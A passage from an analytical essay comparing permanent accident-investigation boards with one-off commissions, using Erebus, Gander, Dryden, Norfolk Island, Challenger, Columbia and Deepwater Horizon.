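After the crash, the airline's chief executive ordered staff to gather every document about the Antarctic flights into one file and shred the rest. He said he meant only surplus copies and wanted to prevent leaks. An airline employee collected the co-pilot's briefing papers from his home the day after the crash, and they never reappeared. Mahon concluded that airline witnesses had followed a planned deception and told him "an orchestrated litany of lies". He also ordered the airline to pay $150,000 toward the inquiry's cost.

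The airline went to court, and in December 1981 the Court of Appeal held that Mahon had no authority to make the finding of conspiracy and had reached it unfairly. It also cancelled the costs order. The witnesses had not known that he suspected them of a cover-up, so they had no proper chance to answer. For example, three of the five judges jointly noted that managers who knew nothing about this kind of whiteout might have said so in their defense.

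Mahon resigned from the bench and appealed to the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court. He lost in October 1983, although the judges praised his "brilliant and painstaking investigative work", according to Lawlink (2020), a network of law firms. They also thought he had been short of time. The commission had dropped a plan to collect written statements from witnesses in advance, so the airline's evidence came out in pieces, which made Mahon more suspicious of its managers.

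Neither court ruled on why the aircraft crashed. The Court of Appeal said it was not hearing an appeal on causes, and erebus.co.nz's *Privy Council Judgement* makes the same point about the later case. People in New Zealand still argue about the cause, according to NZHistory's *Erebus disaster*. A minister tabled Mahon's report in Parliament only in 1999, and some of those involved in the investigations objected that he should have tabled the judgments with it.

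The judge, who had sweeping powers and sat alone, made a serious procedural mistake that gave his critics a reason to dismiss his other findings. The commission had no staff left to defend its work, separate the sound findings from the unsound one or press for changes.

### A board divided over Gander

On 12 December 1985, a chartered Arrow Air DC-8 carrying American soldiers home crashed on take-off at Gander, Newfoundland, killing 256 people. Canada already had a permanent investigator, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board, which was separate from the transport department but still reported to Parliament through the transport minister. Gander was the board's largest investigation, and the board was abolished after the dispute that followed.

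*Advancing Safety* (Hyndman, 1994), a review of the board that replaced the Canadian Aviation Safety Board, describes the quarrel. Some of the older board's nine members had been in conflict with the chairman and the staff since before the Gander crash. After 34 months, the majority concluded that ice on the wings had probably caused the crash. The other four members published a dissent arguing for a fire in flight, possibly after an explosion. Officials in the transport department kept writing a technical review that cast doubt on the board's findings, even after their minister had accepted them.

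In March 1989 the minister asked Willard Estey, a former Supreme Court judge, to review the record. Estey concluded that the evidence did not support the finding about ice. He also saw no sign that another investigation would do better, and the minister closed the case. More than three years after the deadliest air crash on its soil, Canada had no accepted explanation for it.

Hyndman's account comes from a commission that was judging the successor board and had reason to stress how much that board had inherited. But no one disputes the split, the dissent or Estey's conclusion. Experts can reasonably disagree about poor evidence, and a board that publishes its dissents is honest about the uncertainty. The Gander board could not manage its disagreement because its members had already stopped trusting each other and the staff whose analysis they were supposed to judge.

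### Dryden and the ice on the wings

On 10 March 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed just after taking off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow and ice on its wings, killing 24 people. The Gander investigation had prompted an official notice warning pilots about ice, but the airline had never received it. The warning was sound whatever caused the Gander crash, so the failure was in getting it adopted.

The transport minister took the Dryden investigation away from the board and gave it to Virgil Moshansky, an Alberta judge, saying this would keep it clear of the controversy.

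In his final report, published in 1992, Moshansky examined why an experienced captain had taken off without having the wings de-iced. The jet's auxiliary power unit, which starts the engines, was out of order, and Dryden had no ground equipment that could start them. The crew could not have the aircraft de-iced with an engine running, and shutting down both engines would have stranded them with a full load of passengers. Moshansky held the captain responsible for his decision, but also asked who had put the captain in that position. The airline had brought the jet into service without proper manuals or flight-planning support. Transport Canada, the regulator, had audited the airline without examining its new jet operation.

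This was the kind of diagnosis people hope for from a commission. It led Canada to tighten its ban on taking off with ice or snow on the wings, and Transport Canada set up a project to work through Moshansky's recommendations.

Even so, the government still wanted a permanent board. On the day it announced Moshansky's appointment, it also promised a law to create a new one.

### The board that kept its distance

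In the early 1970s, a Canadian general had recommended a single independent board for all forms of transport. Three attempts to create one failed when elections intervened. Parliament passed the law in 1989, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada began work in March 1990. It covered air, sea, rail and pipelines, and reported to Parliament through a minister with no responsibility for transport.

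Parliament also required an independent commission to review the law after three years. Louis Hyndman and two colleagues heard from some 250 people and hired eleven experts to assess a sample of the board's reports. They approved of the basic design, but their main criticism was that the board had misunderstood the purpose of its independence.

Parliament had made the board independent so that it could challenge the regulator, but the board had instead put up barriers between itself and the transport industry, and between its members and their own investigators. Members had almost no contact with people directly involved in an accident. *Legislation and Policy*, a chapter of the review, concludes that the board's reluctance to use the industry's expertise made its inquiries less thorough. Investigators needed people who understood new technology and the pressures on managers, and who could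 say whether a recommendation would work. The commissioners wanted outside observers to have a larger part in investigations, under the control of the board's investigator. This would have brought Canada closer to the American party system.

The commissioners also found that the board tended to avoid commenting strongly on the government's safety programs. Board members worried that readers would infer blame from their findings, so some reports were too vague to be useful. The commissioners thought this was a mistake, since the law already gave the board the power it needed to publish what it found.

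Hyndman and his colleagues traced much of this caution to memories of the old board's failure over Gander. Members of Parliament had written the new law in a crisis and tried to prevent another quarrel, for example by giving the directors of investigations exclusive control over their work. The new board also took over much of the old board's structure and applied procedures designed for aviation to ships and trains.

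The commissioners did not settle how closely a board should work with the companies it investigates. Much of their evidence came from carriers, manufacturers and unions, which had an interest in taking part in investigations, and RAND's objection to the American party system would apply to their involvement too. But a board without outside experts has to get that knowledge elsewhere, and the new Canadian board often failed to do so.

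### The ditching off Norfolk Island

Twenty years after Hyndman's report, the Canadian board was itself reviewing the work of a permanent investigator in Australia. On the night of 18 November 2009, a small Pel-Air jet carrying a patient from Samoa could not land at Norfolk Island, where it was due to refuel, because of bad weather. With fuel running out, the crew put the jet down in the sea. All six people aboard survived.

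The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its report in August 2012, almost three years later. It focused on the crew's incomplete planning and late assessment of the weather. A television program attacked the report, and a Senate committee held an inquiry. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the senators accused the bureau of defending its conclusions without solid evidence and of deflecting suggestions that the operator and the aviation regulator had contributed to the accident.

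The bureau then asked the Transportation Safety Board of Canada to examine how it had done the work. The board's *Independent review of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation methodologies and processes* (2014) describes a series of ordinary management failures.

The most damaging problem was a misunderstanding about the regulator's own investigation of the ditching, which was running at the same time. After a briefing in December 2009, the bureau's lead investigator believed he should not cover the same ground, while his managers believed it was clear that the bureau's work was fully independent. Nobody noticed the difference, so the bureau held only two interviews with managers and pilots at Pel-Air. It therefore could not tell whether the crew's poor fuel planning was their own failing or normal practice at the company.

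The bureau missed other evidence for similar reasons. The lead investigator did not ask for the regulator's special audit of Pel-Air, because he feared that reading it would bias him. The bureau did not know that the regulator had also written an internal report criticising its own supervision of the company. It decided against recovering the flight recorders, which would have cost more than A$200,000.

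Three internal reviewers found problems with the facts, analysis and conclusions of the draft report, but the bureau never followed up many of their concerns. The commissioners who run the bureau reviewed the draft 31 months after the accident, when it was too late to collect some of the missing evidence.

The Canadian reviewers also looked at two other Australian investigations and found that the same methods had worked well when staff followed them. This suggests that the problem was poor supervision rather than the bureau's methods. However, the evidence is weakened by the fact that the bureau had proposed both comparison cases.

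The bureau accepted the criticism and reopened the investigation with a new team. The second report came out in November 2017, eight years after the ditching, and examined the operator and the regulator at far greater length.

### What railway investigators look for

The Erebus and Norfolk Island investigations are famous because they went wrong. To see what permanent boards usually find, researchers have to read their routine reports. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) covers 35 railway reports from three Scandinavian boards, all that the boards published in 2008 and 2009 except those on trams, subways and general themes.

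The researchers marked every sentence in each report's analysis section that described a cause, which they defined as something necessary but not sufficient for the accident. They sorted the causes into three levels. The lowest covered equipment, physical processes and staff actions, the middle covered companies and their management, and the highest covered regulators, industry associations and government.

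| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average pages per report | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Equipment and staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The boards wrote reports of very different lengths but divided their attention in almost the same way. Board C's 3 per cent is about four sentences on regulators or government across eight reports. A second person coded about a third of the reports. The two coders picked out the same sentences 80 per cent of the time and put 96 per cent of those at the same level, so the pattern does not depend on one reader's judgment.

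Cedergren and Petersen also interviewed two people from each board. Each board had at most four railway investigators, and most of them came from technical or operational jobs such as driving trains or maintaining equipment. Cedergren and Petersen concluded that investigators concentrate on what they already know. Two of the boards used formal analysis methods and the third used none, but this made little difference to the balance of causes they identified.

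The figures show what the reports discuss, not how much weight the investigators gave it. A broken wheel may take ten sentences to describe and a missing regulation only one. The explanation about investigators' backgrounds is plausible but untested, because all three boards had hired similar people. The study included no commissions, so it cannot show whether a commission would have paid more attention to higher-level causes.

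The paper also lists three reasons, taken from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, why investigators stop looking for causes: the information runs out, they reach a familiar abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or they find something they can fix. At Norfolk Island the information ran out because the bureau had not collected it. At Erebus a pilot flying too low was a very familiar explanation.

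### How much of this was due to permanence?

Lack of independence only partly explains these failures. Chippindale was legally independent and criticised the regulator. The Australian bureau was also independent, but its lead investigator acted as if it were not. At Gander, the board's link to the transport minister gave officials a way to undermine its findings, but it did not cause the disagreement among the board's members.

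At Erebus the method of investigation mattered more. At the commission's hearings, the airline had to defend its account in public against lawyers for people with opposing interests. Chippindale's investigation had no comparable hearings. A permanent board can hold them, as the NTSB does. Hyndman and his colleagues urged the Canadian board to hold more, partly so that governments would feel less need to appoint commissions.

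Bad governance destroyed the Canadian Aviation Safety Board, but its permanence made the damage worse. Members of a commission who disagree can publish a dissent, and their work then ends. But the board members who had fought over Gander were still in office when the jet crashed at Dryden, and the minister could not trust them to investigate it. Their successors inherited the old procedures and a fear of controversy.

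Permanence may also partly explain the narrow focus of the Scandinavian reports. A board that hires former train drivers and keeps them for decades will probably keep finding the kinds of problems train drivers notice. It could correct this by keeping its permanent staff and also hiring people who understand management and regulation.

Being permanent also allowed the Australian bureau to reopen its own case in 2014 and publish a better report. Mahon's commission had disbanded, so only a court could revisit his finding of conspiracy, and all it could do was strike the finding out.

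None of these bodies corrected its own failure before outsiders intervened, even when its staff had seen the problem. The Australian bureau's internal reviewers had identified the weaknesses in the Norfolk Island draft, but its managers acted only after a television program and a Senate inquiry. Canada's Parliament took a better approach by requiring an outside review in the law that created the new board, although it required only one.

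## Challenger and Columbia: two commissions, one agency

A one-off commission has no old habits, but it disbands before anyone can see whether its advice has a lasting effect. Two accidents at NASA, the US space agency, offer an unusual chance to check for one. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people aboard each time. A different commission investigated each loss, and the Columbia investigators looked closely at what NASA had done with the recommendations from the Challenger investigation.

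### Why Reagan went outside NASA

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and NASA immediately set up an interim panel to investigate. Three days later President Reagan decided to appoint outsiders instead. He worried that a NASA investigation might look like a whitewash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe* (1986).

Ronald Reagan's Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident became known as the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, the former secretary of state William Rogers. Neil Armstrong was vice chairman. The other members included the test pilot Chuck Yeager, the astronaut Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman.

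The commission had modest formal powers. The executive order of 3 February (Reagan Library, 1986) required other agencies to give it information and NASA to provide it with staff, money and offices. It had 120 days to report and would dissolve 60 days after that. It began without subpoena power, although a White House spokesman said Reagan would grant it if necessary. Rogers told reporters that the inquiry was not adversarial toward NASA.

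The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, was formally weaker than the NTSB and depended on NASA, the agency it was investigating. It still reported on 6 June 1986, about four months after its appointment. Annex 13, the international standard for aviation accident investigations, gives an aviation authority twelve months.

### The seal and the telephone call

The physical cause of the Challenger accident was a faulty joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Hot gas blew past a rubber O-ring meant to seal the joint, and the structure failed. NASA would probably have discovered this on its own, because its preliminary studies already pointed to a booster on the day Reagan named the commission.

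The findings about the decision to launch were more damaging. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts a telephone conference on the evening before the launch, in which 34 people at two NASA centers and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the unusually cold forecast. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stop the O-rings from sealing properly, so they recommended a delay and proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's booster manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. After two and a half hours, the call ended with a decision to fly.

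The officials who made the final decision did not know all of this, and the commissioners thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had. The commissioners also objected that NASA had made the contractor prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of asking for proof that it was safe.

After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Its chapter "The Silent Safety Program" reported that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference, and that the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one.

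The commission made nine recommendations. It asked NASA to redesign the joint under outside supervision, strengthen the shuttle program manager, create an independent safety office and fly no more often than its resources allowed. It also criticised the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way into space, which had put NASA under "relentless pressure" to launch more often. A commission of famous people who answered to the president could write this more easily than an internal panel, which would have been criticising its own superiors and national policy.

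Some of the advice was easy for NASA to accept. It had already begun redesigning the booster and reviewing critical parts when the report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management*. In July the agency sent the president its plans in *Implementation of the Recommendations* (1986). The shuttle flew again in September 1988.

### A board within two hours

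NASA lost contact with Columbia at 8:59 on the morning of 1 February 2003, about 16 minutes before it was due to land. At 10:30 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board that NASA had designed after the Challenger accident as part of a contingency plan.

The plan gave seats to whoever held certain government jobs, including the Air Force's chief of safety, the commander of the Naval Safety Center and the head of accident investigation at the FAA. O'Keefe chose a retired admiral, Harold Gehman, as chairman. The board held its first formal meeting the next evening. In 1986, the members of the Rogers Commission were not announced until the sixth day.

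However, NASA had also written the board's charter, and within a week the members decided it did not make them independent enough. They asked for their own staff, budget and records. They also wanted the chairman to be able to appoint more members, dissenters to be able to publish minority reports, and Congress, the public and the astronauts' families to receive the report at the same time as NASA. O'Keefe signed a new charter on 18 February.

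The board could then include people whom the plan had left out. The five new members included a Nobel laureate in physics, the director of a space policy institute and Sally Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission. Gehman also asked O'Keefe to remove the managers responsible for Columbia's last flight from the work supporting the investigation. The board later moved its documents off a NASA database. It had more than 120 staff of its own but still depended on about 400 NASA engineers.

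In its first week, the Columbia board studied how the Rogers Commission, the NTSB and the military safety centers worked. It decided to carry out a safety investigation and left questions of personal responsibility to NASA and Congress. Like the military investigators, it promised witnesses confidentiality and did not put them under oath. Only the board's 13 members and a few staff could read the interviews.

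This was nearly the opposite of Mahon's method at Erebus, where lawyers cross-examined the airline's managers in public. Both inquiries uncovered serious problems in management, so neither method seems essential. But outsiders can't check the conclusions that rest on confidential interviews. The NTSB's public docket allows more checking.

### A piece of foam

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing, breaking a heat-resistant panel. During re-entry 16 days later, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the aluminum structure until the wing failed.

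Some people at NASA found it hard to believe that foam could do this. In press briefings after the accident, the shuttle program manager still discounted foam as a probable cause. NASA had never tested what would happen if foam from that part of the tank struck the front edge of a wing.

In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam from a gas gun at a panel taken from another shuttle, at about the speed of the original impact. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across. The test could not reproduce exactly what happened to Columbia, but it refuted the objection that foam was too light to break the panel.

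### How the danger became normal

Gehman's board gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam. Ride had noticed "echoes" of Challenger during the investigation, and the board tried to explain how NASA had made such a similar mistake twice.

| | Challenger's O-rings | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Serious warning | January 1985: after three very cold nights, hot gas reached the backup seal | October 2002: a large piece of foam damaged a booster |
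| Official response | Staff closed the problem in the tracking system in the month before the launch | Managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight |
| Missing evidence | How cold affects the seals | How foam affects the front edge of a wing |
| What engineers wanted | To delay the launch | Pictures of the shuttle in orbit |
| What managers believed | Earlier reviews had shown the risk was acceptable | Foam damage was a maintenance problem |

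In both cases, the first damage violated the shuttle's design requirements. Engineers analysed it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it and recommended flying again. That decision changed the standard for the next flight, because similar damage was now within NASA's experience and needed less explanation. Each successful landing looked like evidence of a safety margin, so if a crew came home with slightly worse damage, that became part of the experience too.

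Feynman compared NASA's decisions to keep flying with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison relied too much on hindsight. A person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, but before each flight NASA's managers had been through a formal review in which the known problems were declared acceptable.

This explanation is persuasive, but the two histories were not identical. Booster engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried documents before Challenger, and the board found no such trail about foam. The board had also consulted Diane Vaughan and applied her idea of the normalization of deviance, which came from Challenger, to the foam. Investigators who start with a theory about one accident may find it too easily in another. The board's claim that old problems had returned is stronger where it can be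 checked against specific recommendations from 1986.

### What became of two recommendations

The Rogers Commission found that project managers felt more loyal to their own NASA centers than to the shuttle program. It wanted the program manager to have clear authority over all shuttle work and funding. NASA responded by moving program management from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters in Washington.

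This arrangement lasted about ten years. In February 1996, NASA administrator Daniel Goldin returned the program to Johnson as part of a wider policy of handing management to the centers. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, warned that this would restore the flawed structure that existed before Challenger. Goldin heard him out several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

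Goldin did not have to reject the commission's advice openly, because the recommendation had been about the manager's authority, and managers at Johnson would have authority over shuttle work at the other centers. But Johnson and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama were old rivals, and NASA had moved the program to headquarters to prevent a repeat of the communication failures of 1986.

The commission had also recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programs it checked. NASA created the office in July 1986, within weeks of the report, but did not give it that authority. Each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director and got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

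In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that NASA still did not have an independent and effective safety organisation. It urged NASA to fund safety centrally, but NASA never did. By 1991 some people thought NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated inspection system. In 1996 NASA handed much of the safety work to a private company under a contract that removed tens of thousands of government inspections. Gehman's investigators later found one person holding at least three safety jobs at once.

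NASA fully adopted the change in program management but later reversed it, so of the four steps of learning, the one that failed was memory. The safety office was only partly independent from the start, which was a failure of adoption.

Budget pressure contributed to both accidents. The shuttle budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, and the program's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The White House and Congress had pressed for many of these cuts. The Rogers Commission could warn against asking too much of NASA, but it no longer existed when politicians cut the budget.

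### The permanent panel NASA already had

NASA had a permanent body monitoring safety long before Challenger, so a permanent investigator would not necessarily have prevented the erosion. Congress created that body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. The panel reviews NASA's safety studies and operations. It is technically independent, although most of its support staff are full-time NASA employees and the law lets NASA employees fill up to four of its nine seats.

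The panel's record was mixed. In 1985 it gave NASA good advice, which NASA ignored, to stop treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle, meaning one that could fly routinely. In November 1996 the panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that streamlining the program "has not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". Three years later, after several close calls, a temporary team gave a much sterner and better assessment. It found that NASA was using past success to justify more risk and that the agency's safety organisation was not independent enough.

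The panel is an imperfect stand-in for a board like the NTSB because it advised on safety policy and did not investigate accidents. Staff at a permanent investigator could have kept the 1986 recommendation on the safety office open, rated NASA's response unacceptable and objected publicly when Goldin moved the program. But the NTSB put the same kind of pressure on the FAA over ADS-B In without success.

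A permanent investigator might have made more difference by looking into near misses. An office that investigated only shuttle accidents would have had almost nothing to do between 1986 and 2003. About three months passed between the foam strike of October 2002 and Columbia's launch, and the NTSB issued its urgent recommendations on the Potomac collision in less than half that time. An investigator who could see NASA's records, and who treated that foam strike as a serious incident, might have insisted on a test before the next flight. This is speculative, since the investigator would first have had to disagree with NASA's engineers about a problem they considered minor.

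The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a permanent technical authority inside NASA, with more power than either kind of adviser. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to waive a technical requirement.

One model was the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reason for every technical requirement, so a later official who wants to change one can find out why it exists. From 1996 the office also taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people. NASA had no comparable training based on its own accidents, and some of its senior managers had recently attended the Navy's course. The Navy program had never had a reactor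 accident, but it was also better protected from budget pressure than NASA, so its training can't fully explain that record.

### Reports written for show

NASA's experience fits with research on the aftermath of other disasters. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), argues that official reports seldom lead to real learning. Governments may change policy before anyone has investigated, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials may publish an incomplete report that protects them, as he says the White House did after Hurricane Katrina. Or they may make changes that have little to do with the investigators' recommendations.

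Birkland calls the resulting reports "fantasy learning documents" because people produce them largely to show that they are doing something. People with an existing project often present it as the lesson of a disaster. Even a careful investigation may change nothing if officials delay or the remedy costs too much. Birkland counts a case as real learning only when a thorough investigation leads to changes based on its findings.

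Birkland uses the Columbia board as his example of success, citing NASA's much closer inspections of the shuttle's heat shield and its steps to prevent damage from foam. These are technical changes, and the board had warned that fixing the hardware would not be enough. By the same standard, the Rogers Commission would have looked like a success in 1988, when NASA had redesigned the joint, moved the program to headquarters and opened a safety office. Anyone judging a report a few years after its release will tend to overestimate how much people have learned. Birkland's short article also relies on examples and does not count how often each outcome occurs.

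According to *Governing after crisis* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2008), an organisation might adopt a reform in name only because leaders under heavy criticism sometimes have to make symbolic gestures. NASA may have created its safety office in good faith, but an office without the recommended authority would have satisfied critics just as quickly.

### Arranging a commission in advance

The Columbia board was a pre-arranged commission, a third form alongside permanent boards and ordinary one-off commissions. It had no full-time staff before the accident and disbanded afterwards, but NASA had already decided how to activate it and which officials would serve. This form suits events that are too rare to keep a permanent staff busy but too serious to leave until a politician decides to act.

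The arrangement gave the board a very fast start, and several of its first members were already professional accident investigators or safety managers. It also left the president no choice about whether to investigate. But NASA still had influence over the investigation of its own accident, because it had written the charter and its administrator picked the chairman and approved the budget. The board became more independent because its members objected and O'Keefe agreed. Another administrator might have refused or argued for months. A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the charter, the funding and the power to obtain evidence in law before any accident.

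A pre-arranged commission still can't follow up on its own advice. The Rogers Commission asked NASA for a single progress report to the president after a year. Gehman's board tried to do better by asking NASA to report to Congress on its reorganisation every year, as part of the budget process. It also made 15 of its 29 recommendations conditions for flying the shuttle again, according to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*. An agency that wants to resume flights has a strong reason to meet such conditions.

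Most of the 15 recommendations dealt with foam, inspections, cameras and other technical matters. NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the independent technical authority and safety organisation before the next launch, but neither had to be operating by then. Brigadier General Duane Deal, a board member, doubted that NASA would make all the required changes before it flew again. Warwick reported in Flight International that Deal also thought his colleagues had buried or dropped some of the tougher recommendations.

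## Deepwater Horizon, investigated by a board and a commission

A commission and a permanent board both investigated the blowout of BP's Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, whereas only commissions had investigated NASA's two accidents. President Obama's commission reported in January 2011, less than nine months after the blowout. The US Chemical Safety Board published its last volumes in April 2016. By then the board had better evidence and could explain things the commission could not, but officials had spent the intervening years rewriting the rules.

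### How the well blew out

BP held the lease and designed the well. Transocean owned and operated the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and Halliburton mixed and pumped the cement. On the day of the accident, the crew was closing the well temporarily so that a production facility could extract the oil later. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out of the well but did not form a proper seal. BP and Transocean staff tested it by lowering the pressure inside the well and wrongly concluded from the result that the cement was holding.

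The crew then began removing the drilling mud, a heavy fluid whose weight holds oil and gas down. The only barrier left was the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing and cutting devices on the sea floor, which was open. Oil and gas rose for almost an hour before anyone noticed. The crew closed the preventer once the flow reached the rig, but the oil and gas already above it kept rising and exploded. An automatic system should then have cut the drillpipe and sealed the well, but it failed. Eleven people died, 17 were seriously injured, and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped.

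### A small board with a late start

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act because of growing frustration that existing agencies were not investigating chemical disasters adequately. It modeled the board on the NTSB, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). The board did not start work until 1998. It is far smaller than the NTSB, with fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million.

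The board can subpoena evidence but cannot write rules or punish companies, which is the job of regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, told WTOP News that regulators mainly ask whether a company broke an existing rule. The board can also examine causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or a change of management.

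The board's investigators usually begin work within a day or two of an accident. They did not start on Macondo until July 2010, after Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, two leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to ask for an investigation. The congressmen chose the board because it had investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, and already knew a good deal about how BP managed safety.

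The board was therefore brought in for its institutional memory. But because it waited for politicians to ask, it lost the main speed advantage that a permanent body is supposed to have.

### The commission's missing subpoenas

President Obama created his commission on 21 May 2010, a month after the blowout. *Executive Order 13543* (2010) allowed up to seven members, chosen from "distinguished individuals" who could have backgrounds in science, engineering, the environment or the oil industry. The co-chairs were Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator and governor of Florida, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under the first President Bush. The commission had six months from its first meeting to report, according to Courthouse News, and had to cover the causes of the accident, the response to spills and the future of offshore drilling.

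Some opponents doubted that the commission's members were suited to answering the technical questions. During the House debate on the commission's powers, an article headed "Obama Spill Panel Big on Policy, Not Engineering" went into the Congressional Record. The commission did have a senior adviser on science and engineering, Richard Sears.

The commission never had subpoena power. The Office of Congressman Garamendi explained that the president could not grant it by executive order, so Congress had to pass a law. The House passed a bill on 23 June by 420 votes to 1 (ProPublica, *House Vote 382*), but Senate Republicans blocked it because they wanted to attach a proposal for a second commission, appointed by Congress (International Business Times, *Push to Empower Obama's Spill Panel Fails Again*). They had objected four times by 29 September, when a senator told colleagues that Graham and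 Reilly's investigators had "encountered resistance to full responses to their questions" (Congressional Record, 2010).

A commission has to get its powers after the disaster, when the companies and their political allies know what is at stake. The Chemical Safety Board had held its powers since 1990, but Transocean, which had more witnesses aboard the rig than any other company, refused to accept that the board had jurisdiction and did not fully answer its subpoenas. A federal court ordered Transocean to comply in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2014. For about three years, the board's problem with Transocean was similar to the commission's, even though only the board had subpoena power.

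### The two investigations compared

| | Presidential commission | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Began | May 2010 | July 2010 |
| Reported | January 2011 | June 2014 on the blowout preventer; April 2016 on the companies and regulation |
| Money | Not compared here because its powers and funding were temporary | Normal annual budget, with no extra funding from Congress |
| Access to evidence | Depended on cooperation | Subpoenas, which one company fought in court |
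| Blowout preventer | Reported before testing was complete | Wiring faults in both control units; a bent pipe stopped the cutting ram |
| Companies | Eleven decisions by three companies that increased the risk | Earlier near misses that the companies failed to learn from; unclear division of safety duties |
| Regulation | An underfunded regulator that needed more independence | New rules that required activities but not lower risk |
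| Changes | A separate safety bureau, but still within the Interior Department | By the board's account in 2016, testing of emergency systems was still inadequate |

The two inquiries were not independent. The board had the advantage of going second, as Mahon did at Erebus, and the almost a million documents it collected from 24 companies and other parties included the commission's evidence. The Coast Guard, the National Academy of Engineering and the companies also published reports, so it is hard to say which reform came from which investigation.

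### Two wiring faults and a bent pipe

The board's most important addition is its account of the blowout preventer. Most earlier investigators had reported before the tests on the recovered equipment were complete or had worked without the full data.

The preventer's emergency system had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod. Either could trigger the blind shear ram, which cuts the drillpipe and seals the well. The blue pod had a wiring fault that drained a battery, so it did not work on the day of the accident.

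The yellow pod also had a fault. Two electric coils should have worked together to open one of its valves, but they were wired so that they worked against each other. If both had received power, the valve would have stayed closed, but another drained battery had probably disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve on its own. The emergency system therefore most likely did trigger the ram, but only because one fault cancelled out another.

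The ram still could not seal the well, because the drillpipe had buckled and was lying off center between the blades. The board attributed the buckling to a large difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe. Pipe can buckle this way even after a crew has initially sealed a well, so a crew that closes the preventer may unknowingly disable its last line of defense. Crews can reduce the risk by closing the parts of the preventer in a different order. The investigators believed the same buckling could affect blowout preventers elsewhere in the world, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* (2016).

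An oil company with careful managers could have had the same wiring faults without knowing it, because neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practice required anyone to test the emergency system. The weekly tests covered only the parts that crews used in daily work. For most of the time the rig was drilling at Macondo, the ram was not rated to cut the pipe in use. A company that had read only about bad decisions at BP, Transocean and Halliburton might reasonably have thought that its own managers were careful enough to avoid such an accident.

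The board's reconstruction is still partly inference. Other parties excluded it from some of the equipment testing, so it had to analyse their data afterwards and could not run all the tests it wanted. It did commission separate tests on a similar component.

The board also warned against changing the default setting of the equipment that handled gas reaching the rig. That equipment sent the gas to a separator on board, which was quickly overwhelmed. A different default would have sent the gas over the side, but the board concluded that the equipment would probably have failed anyway under the force of a blowout, and that the change might give crews a false sense of security.

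### From bad decisions to missed warnings

In December 2010 the commission's staff listed 11 decisions by the three companies that had increased the risk. Most saved time, and all but one had a safer alternative, according to CBS News' *Gulf Oil Spill Could Bring New Safety Agency*. Reilly said this disproved the idea that one company was to blame. The staff traced most of the mistakes to poor management, so within a few months the commission had looked well beyond broken equipment and crew errors.

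The board could go further because it had more of the companies' records. Transocean counted 121 well control events across its rigs in 2009, and 71 of them were kicks, in which oil, gas or other fluid starts to enter the well. In the two years before Macondo, gas had got past the preventer and erupted from the pipe above it on two other Transocean rigs. Transocean called such eruptions its "biggest concern" in well control, but did not apply the lessons across the company.

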